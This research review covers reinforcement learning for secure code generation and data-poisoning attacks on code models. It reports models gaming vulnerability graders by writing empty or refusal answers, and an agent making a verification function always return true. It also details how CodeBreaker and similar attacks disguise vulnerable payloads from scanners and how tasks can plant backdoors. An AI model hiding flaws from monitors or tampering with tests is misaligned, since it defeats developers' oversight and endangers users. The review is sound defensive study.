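*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* introduces SecCoderX, which replaces the scanner with an 8-billion-parameter language model. Its developers trained this grader on existing collections of vulnerable and fixed code and on explanations written by GPT-4.1. They also give it the type of weakness each task was designed to bring out, so it doesn't have to search for every possible flaw.

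A learned grader can assess incomplete code in any language, but it isn't especially accurate. Averaged over four benchmarks, the SecCoderX grader found 81% of the vulnerable code, and 59% of its alerts were correct. It did best on R2Vul, which its developers had also used to train it. On PrimeVul, which consists of real flaws, only 50% of its alerts were correct, which would be no better than guessing if half of the test code was vulnerable.

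Even this grader improved the model somewhat. The next table gives the share of code on CWEval that both worked and was safe, with partial credit for passing some of the functional tests.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 30.4% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.9% | 34.3% |

For each of the two 7B models, the change amounts to one or two of the 119 tasks. The gains on CyberSecEval were larger, up to about 5 points, but there another language model judged whether the code worked. Removing the vulnerability grader from the reward lowered the average safety of the larger Qwen model by 6 points, nearly all that training had added. The grader's verdicts therefore seem to have caused the improvement, even though they were noisy.

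### Empty answers and other shortcuts

None of these experiments involved an attacker, but several of the models still learned to exploit their graders. The simplest way to do this is to write nothing. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback (2023)* had warned that a model penalized for errors found by static analysis could avoid the penalty by ending the program immediately. This happened to Yao and colleagues before they added unit tests. When Liu and colleagues used CodeGuru, their model learned to give answers without code, which are always "secure".

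Liu and colleagues therefore gave full reward only to answers that contained code and raised no alerts. A refusal without code got 0.8, because the model should refuse some requests, and refusing is better than writing vulnerable code.

The 0.8 has a side effect that isn't obvious from the number. Suppose that six of eight rollouts are vulnerable and get 0, and the other two are refusals. By the GRPO formula from the first section, each refusal has an advantage of

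$$\frac{0.8 - 0.2}{0.346} \approx 1.73$$

If those two rollouts had been secure programs with a reward of 1, their advantage would also have been 1.73, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards. The lower reward for refusals therefore matters only when the group also contains a secure program. Until the model writes one, training pushes it towards refusing as strongly as it would push it towards secure code. Liu and colleagues counteracted this by mixing in basic security questions that the model was supposed to answer, and the final model rarely refused harmless requests.

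Even with this fix, a short program that ignores most of the request on a security task could earn full reward if it contains some code and raises no alerts. The paper describes unit tests for the ordinary programming tasks but not for the security tasks. The ordinary programming tasks discourage such programs only indirectly.

SecCoderX has no unit tests at all, since its developers considered them too expensive to write for 24,000 prompts. It compares each rollout with the answer that the model gave before training:

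$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

The format term $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the code is correctly marked as code, and $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the grader labels it safe and 0 otherwise. The length term $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the code has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the old answer, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 for larger changes. The term $r_{\text{ast}}$ measures how similar the two programs are in structure, from 0 to 1. Some made-up rollouts show how this works.

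| Rollout | Similarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, same length as the old answer | Any | 2 |
| Judged safe, same length | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| Judged safe, 40% shorter | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Judged safe, empty | 0 | −3 |

An empty program now scores far below a vulnerable one, but a safe program that is 40% shorter also scores below a vulnerable one of the original length. The reward would therefore penalize a good fix that replaces a long, home-made check with a single call to a trusted library. It also can't detect a small change that breaks the program without changing its length or structure. On CWEval, the share of functional tests passed fell by 3 to 4 points for the two Qwen models and rose by 2 for CodeLlama.

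Another safeguard is to run the scanner only on code that passes a basic check. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation (2026)* gives a reward from the linter Pylint only if the code can be parsed. This rules out broken syntax but not an empty function. Kadam's stricter rule rewards a program only if it passes the tests and raises no alerts, so a trivial program gets nothing. But a model whose programs rarely do both has little to learn from.

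### Have models learned to silence a scanner?

Empty programs are easy to notice. A model that kept the vulnerability and learned to hide it would be more worrying. It could add a comment telling the scanner to ignore a line, which many scanners allow, or rewrite the code until it no longer matches the scanner's rule. None of the papers on REAL, PurpCode, SecureCodeRL and SecCoderX reports a model doing either.

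Yao and colleagues mention that models can exploit patterns in detection rules to avoid being caught, but they don't describe a case. They raise this as an objection to methods that apply rules to a model's output without training the model. The evidence that models exploit other graders is clearer. Kadam recounts an incident from the training of a leading model in which an agent planned to get past the tests by making a verification function always return true.

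The lack of reports of models learning to hide vulnerabilities from scanners is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a scanner-based evaluation can't distinguish a model that hides vulnerabilities from one that avoids them. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to attack or read the code that passed and compare the share of hidden flaws before and after training. If alerts fell much faster than successful attacks, that would suggest the model had learned to hide flaws. The small gains on CWEval fit this pattern, but they could also mean that the models learned to avoid the flaws that scanners commonly flag, and that the remaining flaws were ones scanners had never been able to find.

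Suppressing alerts with comments is easy to prevent, because a developer can remove the comments before scanning or configure the scanner to ignore them. Hidden rewrites are harder to prevent, but a model has to produce one by chance before training can reinforce it. The models in these experiments were mostly small and wrote short programs, and safe alternatives such as placeholders were easy to find. A more capable model working on a task where the safe solution is difficult would have a stronger incentive to produce a hidden flaw and would be better able to do so.

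### No one poisoned the training tasks

None of these studies poisoned its tasks. PurpCode came closest to an attack when five university teams tried to make its finished models write insecure code or help with cyberattacks. Liu and colleagues then tested models on 1,000 of the resulting conversations. The share of answers that CodeGuru rated secure rose from 48% for the original 14B model to 79% for the trained one. But the teams could only choose the prompts and had no access to the training data. They were also trying to produce code that CodeGuru would flag, whereas someone planting a disguised payload needs code that it won't flag.

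## Poisoning experiments that disguise vulnerable code from scanners

Since 2021, researchers have built training-data poisoning attacks that are increasingly hard for scanners to detect. In CodeBreaker, the most relevant of these, a language model rewrites a payload until several scanners no longer flag it, and a code model trained on the result learns to write the disguised version. CodeQL, which was not used in the rewriting, caught only about 6% of the disguised code on average. That figure probably overstates the attack's success, because the attackers had looked at CodeQL's results when they designed it.

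### From plain poison to poison in comments

Schuster and colleagues published the first of these attacks in 2021. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) calls it SIMPLE because it doesn't disguise the unsafe code. The attacker collects files that do something safely, such as filling in a web page template, replaces the safe code with an unsafe alternative, and publishes the altered files. A model trained on them learns to suggest the unsafe code in similar files. An existing rule in Semgrep's public collection found every poison file made with the unsafe code used in *TrojanPuzzle*.

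A defender can't count on this, because it requires a rule for the specific payload used. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* tested poison that has no trigger and replaces safe code with vulnerable code that does the same job. Static analysis missed some of the poison and also flagged clean samples.

Aghakhani and colleagues then built two attacks that evade a matching rule. COVERT puts the same unsafe code into comments, which scanners generally skip but the model still reads during training. TrojanPuzzle also leaves out a word that would help identify the payload. Each copy of a poison file replaces it with a random word that also appears earlier in the file, so the model learns to copy the earlier word into the payload. If a user's file contains the real word in the right position, the model copies that word and completes the payload. In one of their test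 cases, more than 98% of the relevant files contained the real word.

The experiments used a model with 350 million parameters, and poison made up 0.2% of the training files. With SIMPLE, at least one of the model's ten suggestions was insecure for 41.9% of the test prompts, compared with 41.3% for COVERT and 20.4% for TrojanPuzzle. Hiding the code in comments barely lowered the success rate, but leaving out part of it roughly halved the rate.

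In both attacks, the trained model still writes the payload as ordinary code, which is the weakness mentioned in the first section. Yan and colleagues repeated all three attacks and reported that static analysis or GPT-4 could detect every insecure suggestion. A developer can also strip the comments before training.

### How CodeBreaker finds a disguise

CodeBreaker, which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts its poison in ordinary code and disguises the payload itself. It starts with a pool that contains the original payload. In each round, GPT-4 rewrites the programs in the pool, and three scanners check the results: Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code, a commercial analyzer. Each rewrite then gets a score,

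$$\text{fitness} = (1-d) \times e$$

where $d$ measures how far the structure of the rewrite differs from the original, from 0 to 1, and $e$ is the number of scanners it evades. The loop stores every rewrite that evades all three, uses the scores to decide which programs to keep working on, and stops when it has enough.

Suppose one rewrite has a similarity $(1-d)$ of 0.9 and evades two scanners, and another has a similarity of 0.7 and evades all three. The second scores higher, at 2.1 compared with 1.8. Any rewrite that evades all three scanners and has a similarity above two-thirds scores higher than every rewrite that evades only two. Among rewrites that evade all three, the one with the smallest change scores highest.

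For 15 types of weakness, the loop needed only 3.0 to 4.2 rounds on average to find ten rewrites that evaded all three scanners.

But the loop never checks whether a rewrite is still vulnerable. It relies on GPT-4 to follow an instruction to preserve what the code does. A rewrite that accidentally fixed the flaw would also evade the scanners, so the evasion rates may be somewhat too high.

The scanners gave the loop only a yes or no, but GPT-4's instructions also identified the Semgrep rule to evade and included an example rewrite that the researchers had written by hand. To prepare these examples, Yan and colleagues studied how Semgrep detects 247 vulnerabilities and grouped its methods by whether they match strings, work out constant values or trace the flow of data. CodeBreaker therefore represents an attacker who has read one scanner's rules carefully and can run several others.

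### How many rewrites passed each scanner

Yan and colleagues examined one case for each of the three detection methods. The first case fills in web pages in a way that can let an attacker's script run in another user's browser, which Semgrep detects by tracking data through the code. The second is a web request that doesn't verify the server's certificate, so an impostor could answer it. The third is a server that accepts connections on all network addresses. Lunghi and colleagues' benchmark required this setting, so whether it is a flaw depends on what the server is for.

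They also replaced GPT-4 in the loop with 20 fixed rewriting methods from earlier research, applied at random. The next table shows the percentage of all rewrites that each scanner passed. Each case and method had more than 100 rewrites.

| Scanner | Web page: fixed methods | Web page: GPT-4 | Certificate: fixed methods | Certificate: GPT-4 | Network: fixed methods | Network: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
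| Semgrep | 0 | 85.5 | 15.7 | 89.7 | 31.0 | 84.3 |
| Snyk Code | 12.9 | 85.5 | 5.9 | 88.8 | 0 | 100 |
| Bandit | 100 | 100 | 15.7 | 100 | 0 | 98.3 |
| SonarCloud (held out) | 100 | 100 | 11.8 | 94.4 | 100 | 100 |
| CodeQL (held out) | 12.9 | 61.8 | 2.0 | 79.4 | 0 | 100 |

In the certificate case, two of the fixed methods' 102 rewrites evaded all five scanners. None did in the other two cases. GPT-4 did far better. In the web page case, the pass rates imply that between 33% and 62% of its rewrites evaded all five, so an attacker would need between 1.6 and 3 rewrites on average to find one that did. The average is at most 1.9 in the certificate case and about 1.2 in the network case, compared with 16 for the three hypothetical independent scanners discussed earlier.

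Part of this advantage arose because GPT-4 was told which rule to evade and which part of the code mattered, while the fixed methods often changed irrelevant parts of the program. One fixed method did work in the certificate case, but the loop also applied it where it served no purpose. A fairer comparison would aim the fixed methods at the same part of the code. They would probably still do worse, because Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4 used some effective kinds of change that weren't among the 20.

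Bandit and SonarCloud passed every rewrite in the web page case, including those from the fixed methods, so their pass rates there are weak evidence of how good GPT-4's disguises were.

Disguised code passes these tests if the rule that flagged the original payload no longer fires. But a grader might penalize any alert, including one about the disguise. To check for such alerts, Yan and colleagues also ran each scanner's full set of security rules on the disguised code for 30 vulnerabilities, and none of the five scanners raised a new alert.

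### Scanners outside the loop

Neither CodeQL nor SonarCloud was used to guide the rewriting, so their results are the most useful to a defender who keeps one scanner private. In the table above, CodeQL caught 38% of the GPT-4 rewrites in the web page case, 21% in the certificate case and none in the network case. But these percentages include rewrites that Semgrep, Snyk Code or Bandit also caught, which an attacker would have discarded.

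In a separate run, Yan and colleagues gave CodeQL only rewrites that had already evaded the other three scanners, 50 for each of the 15 weaknesses. It caught 8%, 2% and 0% in the same three cases. It did best on code that connects to a remote server without properly checking the server's identity, where it caught 38%. It caught none for 8 of the 15 weaknesses and about 6% on average. SonarCloud never caught more than 6% for any weakness.

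Disguises made for Semgrep, Snyk Code and Bandit usually worked on CodeQL too. In the earlier calculation with a 40% miss rate, a held-out scanner would catch 60% of the payloads that had evaded three others if its misses were independent of theirs, and about 4% if it had the same blind spot. CodeQL's average is much closer to 4%.

A truly private scanner may well do better, because Yan and colleagues tried different instructions for GPT-4 on the web page case before the main experiments and measured how often the results evaded CodeQL.

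| Example given to GPT-4 | Requested style | Average similarity to the original | Evaded CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | As simple as possible | 0.77 | 26% |
| First | As complicated as possible | 0.68 | 54% |
| Second | As simple as possible | 0.84 | 92% |
| Second | As complicated as possible | 0.77 | 96% |

With simple rewrites, changing one example raised the evasion rate against CodeQL from 26% to 92%. Yan and colleagues used the second example, which corresponds to the 8% detection rate above. An attacker who couldn't run CodeQL might have chosen the first, and CodeQL would then have caught 74% of the rewrites that evaded the other scanners. The attacker might also have chosen the second anyway, since it kept the code closer to the original. For this weakness, the value of a held-out scanner therefore ranged from very small to large, depending on which example the attacker chose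 without knowing how well either would evade it.

The held-out scanners, CodeQL and SonarCloud, also served as a final filter, since only payloads that evaded all five scanners went into the poisoned training data. The experiments therefore don't show how well the whole attack would work against a scanner that the attacker had never run.

An attacker in that position could plant several disguises at once, so that if a private scanner recognized one and removed it from the training data, the others would remain. Yan and colleagues planted three versions of the web page payload, dividing 420 vulnerable files equally among them. At the most random of three sampling settings, the trained model wrote the three versions in 59, 43 and 17 of 400 suggestions.

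Language models can also check code for vulnerabilities, and they were harder to evade than the scanners. Disguises that worked on the scanners didn't necessarily work on GPT-4, so Yan and colleagues built a second loop to disguise the code further. GPT-4 then missed the targeted flaw in 4 to 10 out of 10 attempts, depending on the weakness. They also gave 30 payloads disguised for GPT-4 to two models not used in the loop. Llama 3 caught 1 of the 30 and Gemini Advanced caught 5.

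GPT-4 also raised false alarms on harmless programs that used the same techniques as the disguises. It flagged all 20 programs that used one technique and 13 of 20 that used another. A grader that penalized anything resembling a disguise would therefore also penalize some legitimate code.

### What the poisoned models wrote

To teach a model to write the disguised code, Yan and colleagues took 20 ordinary files for each case and made seven vulnerable copies of each, with the trigger added. They also kept the 20 originals so that the model would still write safe code when the trigger was absent. These 160 files made up 0.2% of a training set of 80,000 Python files. They trained a 350-million-parameter version of Salesforce's CodeGen on this set for up to three passes.

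Each test used 40 unseen files, each cut off just before the security-relevant code, and the model gave ten suggestions per file. The next table gives the percentage of the 400 suggestions that contained a working payload, averaged over measurements after each of the three passes. The trigger is a comment at the start of the function. CodeBreaker's figures are for the version that evades the five scanners.

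| Case | SIMPLE | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle | CodeBreaker | CodeBreaker without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 39.2% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Certificate | 39.2% | 33.5% | 39.6% | 34.8% | 0.2% |
| Network | 43.5% | 34.8% | 1.9% | 43.9% | 23.2% |

CodeBreaker did about as well as SIMPLE, so the disguise hardly made the payload harder to learn. All these rates are somewhat inflated, because Yan and colleagues tried three settings for sampling randomness and reported the best result each time. TrojanPuzzle's 1.9% is too low, however, because the model's output was often right except that the missing part was in the wrong format. Counting those attempts would raise the figure to 21.3%.

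As the first section noted, a disguise might fail when the model generates its own version of it. For the web page case, Yan and colleagues read 10,800 suggestions by hand, covering three versions of the attack. For the version described above, 97.2% of the payload-related suggestions contained a complete, working copy of the payload. The disguise therefore survived training well, at least in a small model that had seen 140 nearly identical examples.

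Ordinary quality tests would not have revealed the poisoning. The poisoned models predicted ordinary code as well as a model trained on clean data, and Yan and colleagues found no drop in scores on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems.

In the network case, the model wrote the payload in 23.2% of its suggestions even without the trigger, which would reach more victims but also make the attack easier to notice. Triggers that users would type naturally were less reliable. When the trigger was an import statement common in files that make web requests, the success rate in the certificate case fell to about 5%. Yan and colleagues suggest this happened because more than 700 training files already contained the same statement, mostly followed by safe code. In the web page case, a natural import statement still gave a success rate of about 34%.

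### The price of a heavier disguise

A heavier disguise evades more checks but makes the code less similar to the original. Averaged over the 15 weaknesses, rewrites that evaded the scanners had a similarity of 0.76, and those made to evade GPT-4 had 0.46. The amount of change varied a lot between payloads. After the second loop, the web page payload still had a similarity of 0.75, while a payload that used an outdated hashing method fell to 0.30.

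Heavier disguises can also be harder for a model to learn. The most heavily disguised version, designed to evade the web version of ChatGPT, succeeded in 26% of suggestions in the web page case and 19% in the network case, compared with 37% and 44% for the lighter version. The heavier version's payload was longer, and some suggestions ended before the payload was complete. Raising the limit on suggestion length improved the success rate.

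Yan and colleagues also tested whether programmers would notice the payloads. They asked ten people, six of them with security experience, to complete one task with a poisoned model and another with a clean one, without telling them that the study was about security. Nine accepted at least one of the two payloads as written. The tenth edited the code but left the payloads in place. By the researchers' count, eight of the ten accepted the poisoned model's code and seven accepted the clean model's, but the difference wasn't significant.

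This doesn't show that the disguise fooled anyone, because no participant saw an undisguised payload, which they might have accepted just as readily. The tasks also differed between the two models, and with only ten participants, the study could detect only a very large difference. It does suggest that programmers who are only trying to finish a task are unlikely to stop an attack.

### Payloads that nobody disguised

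An attacker doesn't need to disguise vulnerable code that the scanner already misses. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write vulnerable code when the user's code followed a particular formatting style. This trigger is spread over the whole file, and an automatic formatter can add it without the attacker's help. On tasks built from real programs, 90.9% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's suggestions had poor input validation with the trigger, compared with 5.8% without it. For SQL injection, the shares were 35.3% and 1.1%.

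They then ran CodeShield, Meta's tool for checking generated code, on vulnerable code from a smaller poisoned model. The tool caught 74% of the code with command injection, but none of the code with poor input validation, path traversal or cross-site scripting (the flaw in the web page case above). They give no result for SQL injection.

The attack produced these results without disguising the vulnerable code. Tran and colleagues counted code as vulnerable only if CodeQL flagged it, so CodeQL would have caught all of it by definition. CodeShield caught 74% of the poisoned model's command injections both with and without the trigger, so its misses were ordinary false negatives. An attacker who knows that a developer uses only CodeShield can choose a weakness that it doesn't detect. Adding CodeQL would stop this particular attack.

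The attacker in this study also has much more power than one who plants files. They train the model themselves and publish it as a helpful open model, using between 13,638 and 32,706 purpose-made training examples for each weakness. When Tran and colleagues instead mixed the poisoned examples with about 100,000 ordinary programs in a single training set, the model wrote vulnerable code no more often than before. They had to train on the two sets one after the other, which someone who only contributes data can't arrange. A trigger as subtle as formatting may therefore be difficult to plant through data alone.

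Another attack hides the payload from scanners by leaving it out of the poisoned data. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) extends TrojanPuzzle, which requires the user's file to contain the word missing from the payload. In the extended attack, the file can contain a different word, because the poison teaches the model a rule for turning that word into the missing one. The attacker can then choose whose code to attack by using almost any text as the trigger, such as a particular company's licence notice.

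Rubel and colleagues ran Semgrep on undisguised and disguised poisoned files for seven weaknesses, and wrote extra rules where Semgrep's own weren't suitable. Semgrep flagged most of the undisguised files for six weaknesses, and 1,120 of 2,800 for the seventh, path traversal. It flagged none of the disguised files for five weaknesses, and 80 for each of the other two. Those 80 were all copies of one original file that already contained matching code.

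Hiding the payload so completely makes it hard for models to learn. The next table shows how often models wrote the payload when the trigger was present. Poison made up 2% of their training data, ten times the share in CodeBreaker's main experiments.

| Weakness | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 64% | 77% | 73% |
| Weak encryption mode | 57% | 69% | 13% |
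| Unsafe loading of data | 41% | 14% | 12% |
| Missing certificate check | 17% | 15% | 22% |
| Weak password hashing | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The attack also doesn't hide the payload in the model's output, where it appears in its plain form, so a scanner has the same chance of catching it there as any other vulnerable code. Another weakness is that the poison contains made-up names in place of real functions and settings, so much of it would crash if a developer ran it. CodeBreaker is the only one of these attacks designed to evade scanners in both the training data and the model's output.

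### Larger models and smaller shares of poison

Most of this evidence comes from small, old models. CodeBreaker's main target had 350 million parameters and solved few programming problems even before the attack. Yan and colleagues repeated the web page case with a model of 2.7 billion parameters. After three passes through the data, the larger model wrote the payload at least once for 20 of the 40 prompts, compared with 18 for the smaller one. However, 20.5% of the larger model's suggestions contained the payload, compared with 30.8% of the smaller model's.

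Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt the SIMPLE, COVERT, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker attacks in newer models to test a way of detecting poisoned models, described in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. Most of the newer models had 7 billion parameters, and some had up to 34 billion. Tran and colleagues' attack worked on a model with 70 billion. Size alone is therefore unlikely to protect a model, but Rubel and colleagues' results show that particular payloads can be much harder to plant in larger models.

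The share of poison may matter more. Yan and colleagues doubled the training set to 160,000 files without adding poison. Averaged over the basic version of CodeBreaker and the version made to evade GPT-4, the success rate after three passes fell from 33% to 16%. The rate for the most heavily disguised version stayed at about 24%, so the effect depends on the payload. Rubel and colleagues found a sharper difference when they tested a TrojanPuzzle-style attack on path traversal. It had no effect with 0.2% poison, but with 1% the model wrote the payload in 64% of its suggestions.

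Poisoning a dataset can be cheap. Rubel and colleagues cite a price of about $2 for a fake GitHub star and an estimate that some datasets only collect repositories with at least 600 stars, so qualifying one repository would cost about $1,200. Other datasets have no minimum. Once the attacker has worked out how to evade the scanners, disguising the payload takes a few rounds of rewriting by a language model, which adds little to the cost.

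GPT-4, which did that rewriting, dates from 2023. Current models are much better at programming and would probably need less help from hand-written examples. Scanners have also changed, and newer rules may catch some of the 2024 disguises.

All these experiments used Python. Rubel and colleagues expect their method to work in languages such as C with slight changes, but a compiler would reject many of the made-up names that Python accepts until the code runs. The experiments also poisoned only the fine-tuning stage, in which a model learns by imitating examples. The attacker could therefore show the model the disguise, or a pattern for producing the payload, hundreds or thousands of times, which may not be possible in reinforcement learning.

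## Whether such poisons would work in reinforcement learning

Disguise attacks like the one by Yan and colleagues rely on the model imitating poisoned examples, but reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model itself writes. An attacker can put a disguised payload in a task's reference solution, which may get the task past a scanner, but the model normally doesn't see that solution. It would have to produce a disguised payload without being shown one, and the graders would have to score that answer above the others.

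### One group of eight rollouts

Suppose an attacker contributes a coding task with a poisoned test that secure code fails. The model samples eight rollouts. Four are secure, three have vulnerabilities that the scanner flags, and one contains a disguised payload. A rollout gets a reward of 1 if it passes every grader and 0 otherwise.

| Rollouts | Reward, test only | Advantage | Reward, test and scanner | Advantage |
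|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 secure | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 3 plainly insecure | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 1 disguised | 1 | +1 | 1 | +2.65 |

Without a scanner, half the rollouts get the reward. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each insecure rollout has an advantage of +1. With a scanner, only the disguised rollout gets the reward. The mean is then 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331, so its advantage is

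$$\frac{1 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx 2.65$$

The scanner stops training from reinforcing the plainly insecure programs, but it nearly triples the disguised one's advantage. If $k$ of $n$ rollouts get the reward, each rewarded rollout has an advantage of $\sqrt{(n-k)/k}$, so rare successes count for more. In versions of the update that don't divide by the standard deviation, the disguised rollout's advantage rises only from 0.5 to 0.875.

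An equally weighted reward like Yao and colleagues' gives the same advantages if secure code fails every test. But their reward gives credit for the share of tests passed, so secure code that fails only half the tests scores 0.75, while plainly insecure code scores 0.5. A disguised rollout still scores highest, but training favours secure code in any group without one. The attacker therefore needs a test that removes a large part of secure code's reward.

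### The exploration barrier

Under the all-or-nothing reward, a group with no disguised rollout gets eight zeros. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. If each rollout independently has a probability $p$ of being a disguised payload that passes the test, the chance that a group contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

This is an exploration barrier, because training can't reinforce an answer that the model never samples. But the attacker gets many attempts. The last column below assumes that the model sees each of 200 poisoned tasks five times and that $p$ doesn't change.

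| $p$ | At least one in a group of 8 | At least one in 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 99.97% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 55% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 0.8% |

One success probably isn't enough, since a single update usually changes a model very little. The attacker could expect about eight rewarded payloads at 0.1%, but fewer than one at 0.01%.

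Nobody seems to have measured $p$ for disguised payloads. In two of CodeBreaker's three cases, at least a third of GPT-4's rewrites evaded all five scanners, but GPT-4 was told to evade a particular rule. A model that is only trying to solve a task isn't told to do this, so its rate should be far lower.

The barrier is much weaker for vulnerabilities that scanners often miss. In Firouzi and Ghafari's experiment, about 16% of GPT-4o's programs were vulnerable and raised no alert from Semgrep or CodeQL. If every task had that rate, about three-quarters of groups would contain at least one such program. The real share is probably lower, because the misses are likely concentrated in certain tasks. An attacker who will accept one of these weaknesses doesn't need the model to discover a disguise. The barrier mainly protects against weaknesses that scanners catch well, such as a simple SQL injection.

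### What could raise p

The most obvious way around the barrier is to poison an earlier stage of training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that they could either solve or pass by tampering with the files. When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to tamper. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 answers from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained tampering. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to tamper before, did so in 96% of its answers, while Llama3.1-8B still almost never did.

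The examples also seem to have influenced how the models cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen model nearly always rewrote the function that checked the answer, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target number. Fine-tuning data poisoned by an attack like CodeBreaker could similarly teach a model a way to hide vulnerabilities from scanners, which reinforcement learning would then amplify. However, tampering with an unprotected test is much easier than evading several scanners.

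A backdoor planted during fine-tuning may survive reinforcement learning even if the graders never reward it. In *Kerkoporta*, a backdoored coding agent runs a harmful command when it encounters a trigger. The attack worked in 94.8% of trials on a 4-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning, and in 96.2% after 12 further steps of GRPO on clean tasks. On a 9-billion-parameter model, the rate was 84.1% before 22 such steps and 83.8% after them. The harmful command almost never appeared without the trigger, so the graders had almost nothing to penalize. Both GRPO runs were very short, and a longer one might have weakened the backdoor.

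The value of $p$ may also rise as the model improves. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that some kinds of grader flaws surface only as the model improves during training. A developer who finds no disguised payloads in samples from the original model could therefore still get them later in training.

The design of the reward also matters. If three scanners each contribute part of the score, a program that evades one scores higher than a program that evades none, so training can improve the disguise step by step. CodeBreaker's fitness score guides its search in the same way. An all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for partial evasion, so the model would have to find a complete disguise by chance.

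Finally, an attacker who can submit rollouts doesn't have to wait for the model to produce a poisoned one. In decentralized training, different participants generate answers and share them. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) simulated this with a quarter of the participants malicious. The attackers submitted working programs that also imported a library under their control, and honest participants' models learned to do the same in more than half of their programs. One defence stopped this attack by rejecting answers containing words that the shared model was unlikely to have generated, which in effect restored the exploration barrier. A developer who generates all the rollouts in-house isn't exposed to this attack.

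### When the test is neutral

A poisoned test that fails secure code may look suspicious. The attacker could instead use a legitimate test, which secure and insecure code both pass, and rely on the scanner's inability to tell disguised code from secure code. In the example, the four secure rollouts and the disguised one would then each have an advantage of +0.77, and the three plainly insecure ones would each have −1.29. Training would remove the plainly insecure code but would not directly favor the disguised payload over secure code.

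Many training methods penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) explains that, in theory, answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other at the optimum of such a method. Secure code was four times as common as disguised code, so it would remain so. If the plainly insecure code disappeared completely, the secure share would rise from 50% to 80% and the disguised share from 12.5% to 20%. The total insecure share would fall from 50% to 20%, so the scanner would still have helped. If the disguised share had started at 0.1%, it would rise only to about 0.2%.

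In practice, developers often use little or no such penalty. For a single task with its own parameters, ordinary gradient steps then change the odds at a rate proportional to

$$(\pi_s-\pi_d)(1-V)$$

where $\pi_s$ and $\pi_d$ are the probabilities of a particular secure answer and a particular disguised one, and $V$ is the probability that an answer gets the reward. The more common answer gains on the rarer one, and the effect fades as nearly all answers begin to pass. This would normally favour secure code.

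Real models share parameters between tasks, which complicates the prediction. Li and colleagues tested this by training a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that also accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, these wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted answers. When each was accepted on only one problem, their share fell to 2.5%. When the grader accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16% after training, although it fell in five of the ten runs. With the learning rate tripled, it rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

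The reason is that each problem where an answer fails makes the model less likely to give that answer, in proportion to how often the model gives it there. A disguise that earns the reward on only a few poisoned tasks may therefore disappear during training, while one that works throughout the training set is more likely to become common. A trigger could preserve the disguise by keeping it out of tasks where it would be penalized. This is only a toy experiment, but it suggests that a blind spot affecting the whole training set is more dangerous than a flaw in one test.

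It can also be hard to tell whether a test is neutral. Training on Yao and colleagues' unit tests alone nearly eliminated the queries that passed the detector, although most queries passed it at first. The formula predicts the opposite for equally rewarded answers.

### A backdoor planted with 200 tasks

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as essentially robust to poisoned preference data (corrupted judgements about which of two answers is better) because GRPO doesn't use preference data. But a developer may still collect training tasks from outside sources, and *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) showed that poisoned tasks can be enough to plant a backdoor.

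They added 200 poisoned tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 ordinary maths, science or coding tasks, so the poison made up about 2% of the data. They then trained models with GRPO, using eight rollouts per task and leaving the graders unchanged. The aim was to make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, so they designed the poisoned tasks so that a model could earn the reward while complying but would lose it by refusing.

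In the runs with coding tasks, the five models gave harmful answers to 9% to 25% of triggered requests before training. This rose to 63% to 76% after training with the poison, compared with 11% to 26% after training on clean tasks only. The poisoned models performed within one percentage point of the cleanly trained ones on coding, so ordinary quality tests wouldn't have revealed the attack. The number of poisoned tasks mattered more than their share of the data.

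This is good evidence that an attacker can plant a backdoor through reinforcement learning without altering the graders or supplying rollouts. It is much weaker evidence about disguised payloads, because the harmful behaviour here was easy to find through exploration. If a model already gives a harmful answer 9% of the time, more than half of its groups of eight attempts will contain at least one. Guo and colleagues also chose tasks whose rewards varied between attempts by stand-in models. Without this selection, the attack's success rate on three benchmarks was 16 to 19 points lower, as expected if a model learns nothing from groups with equal rewards.

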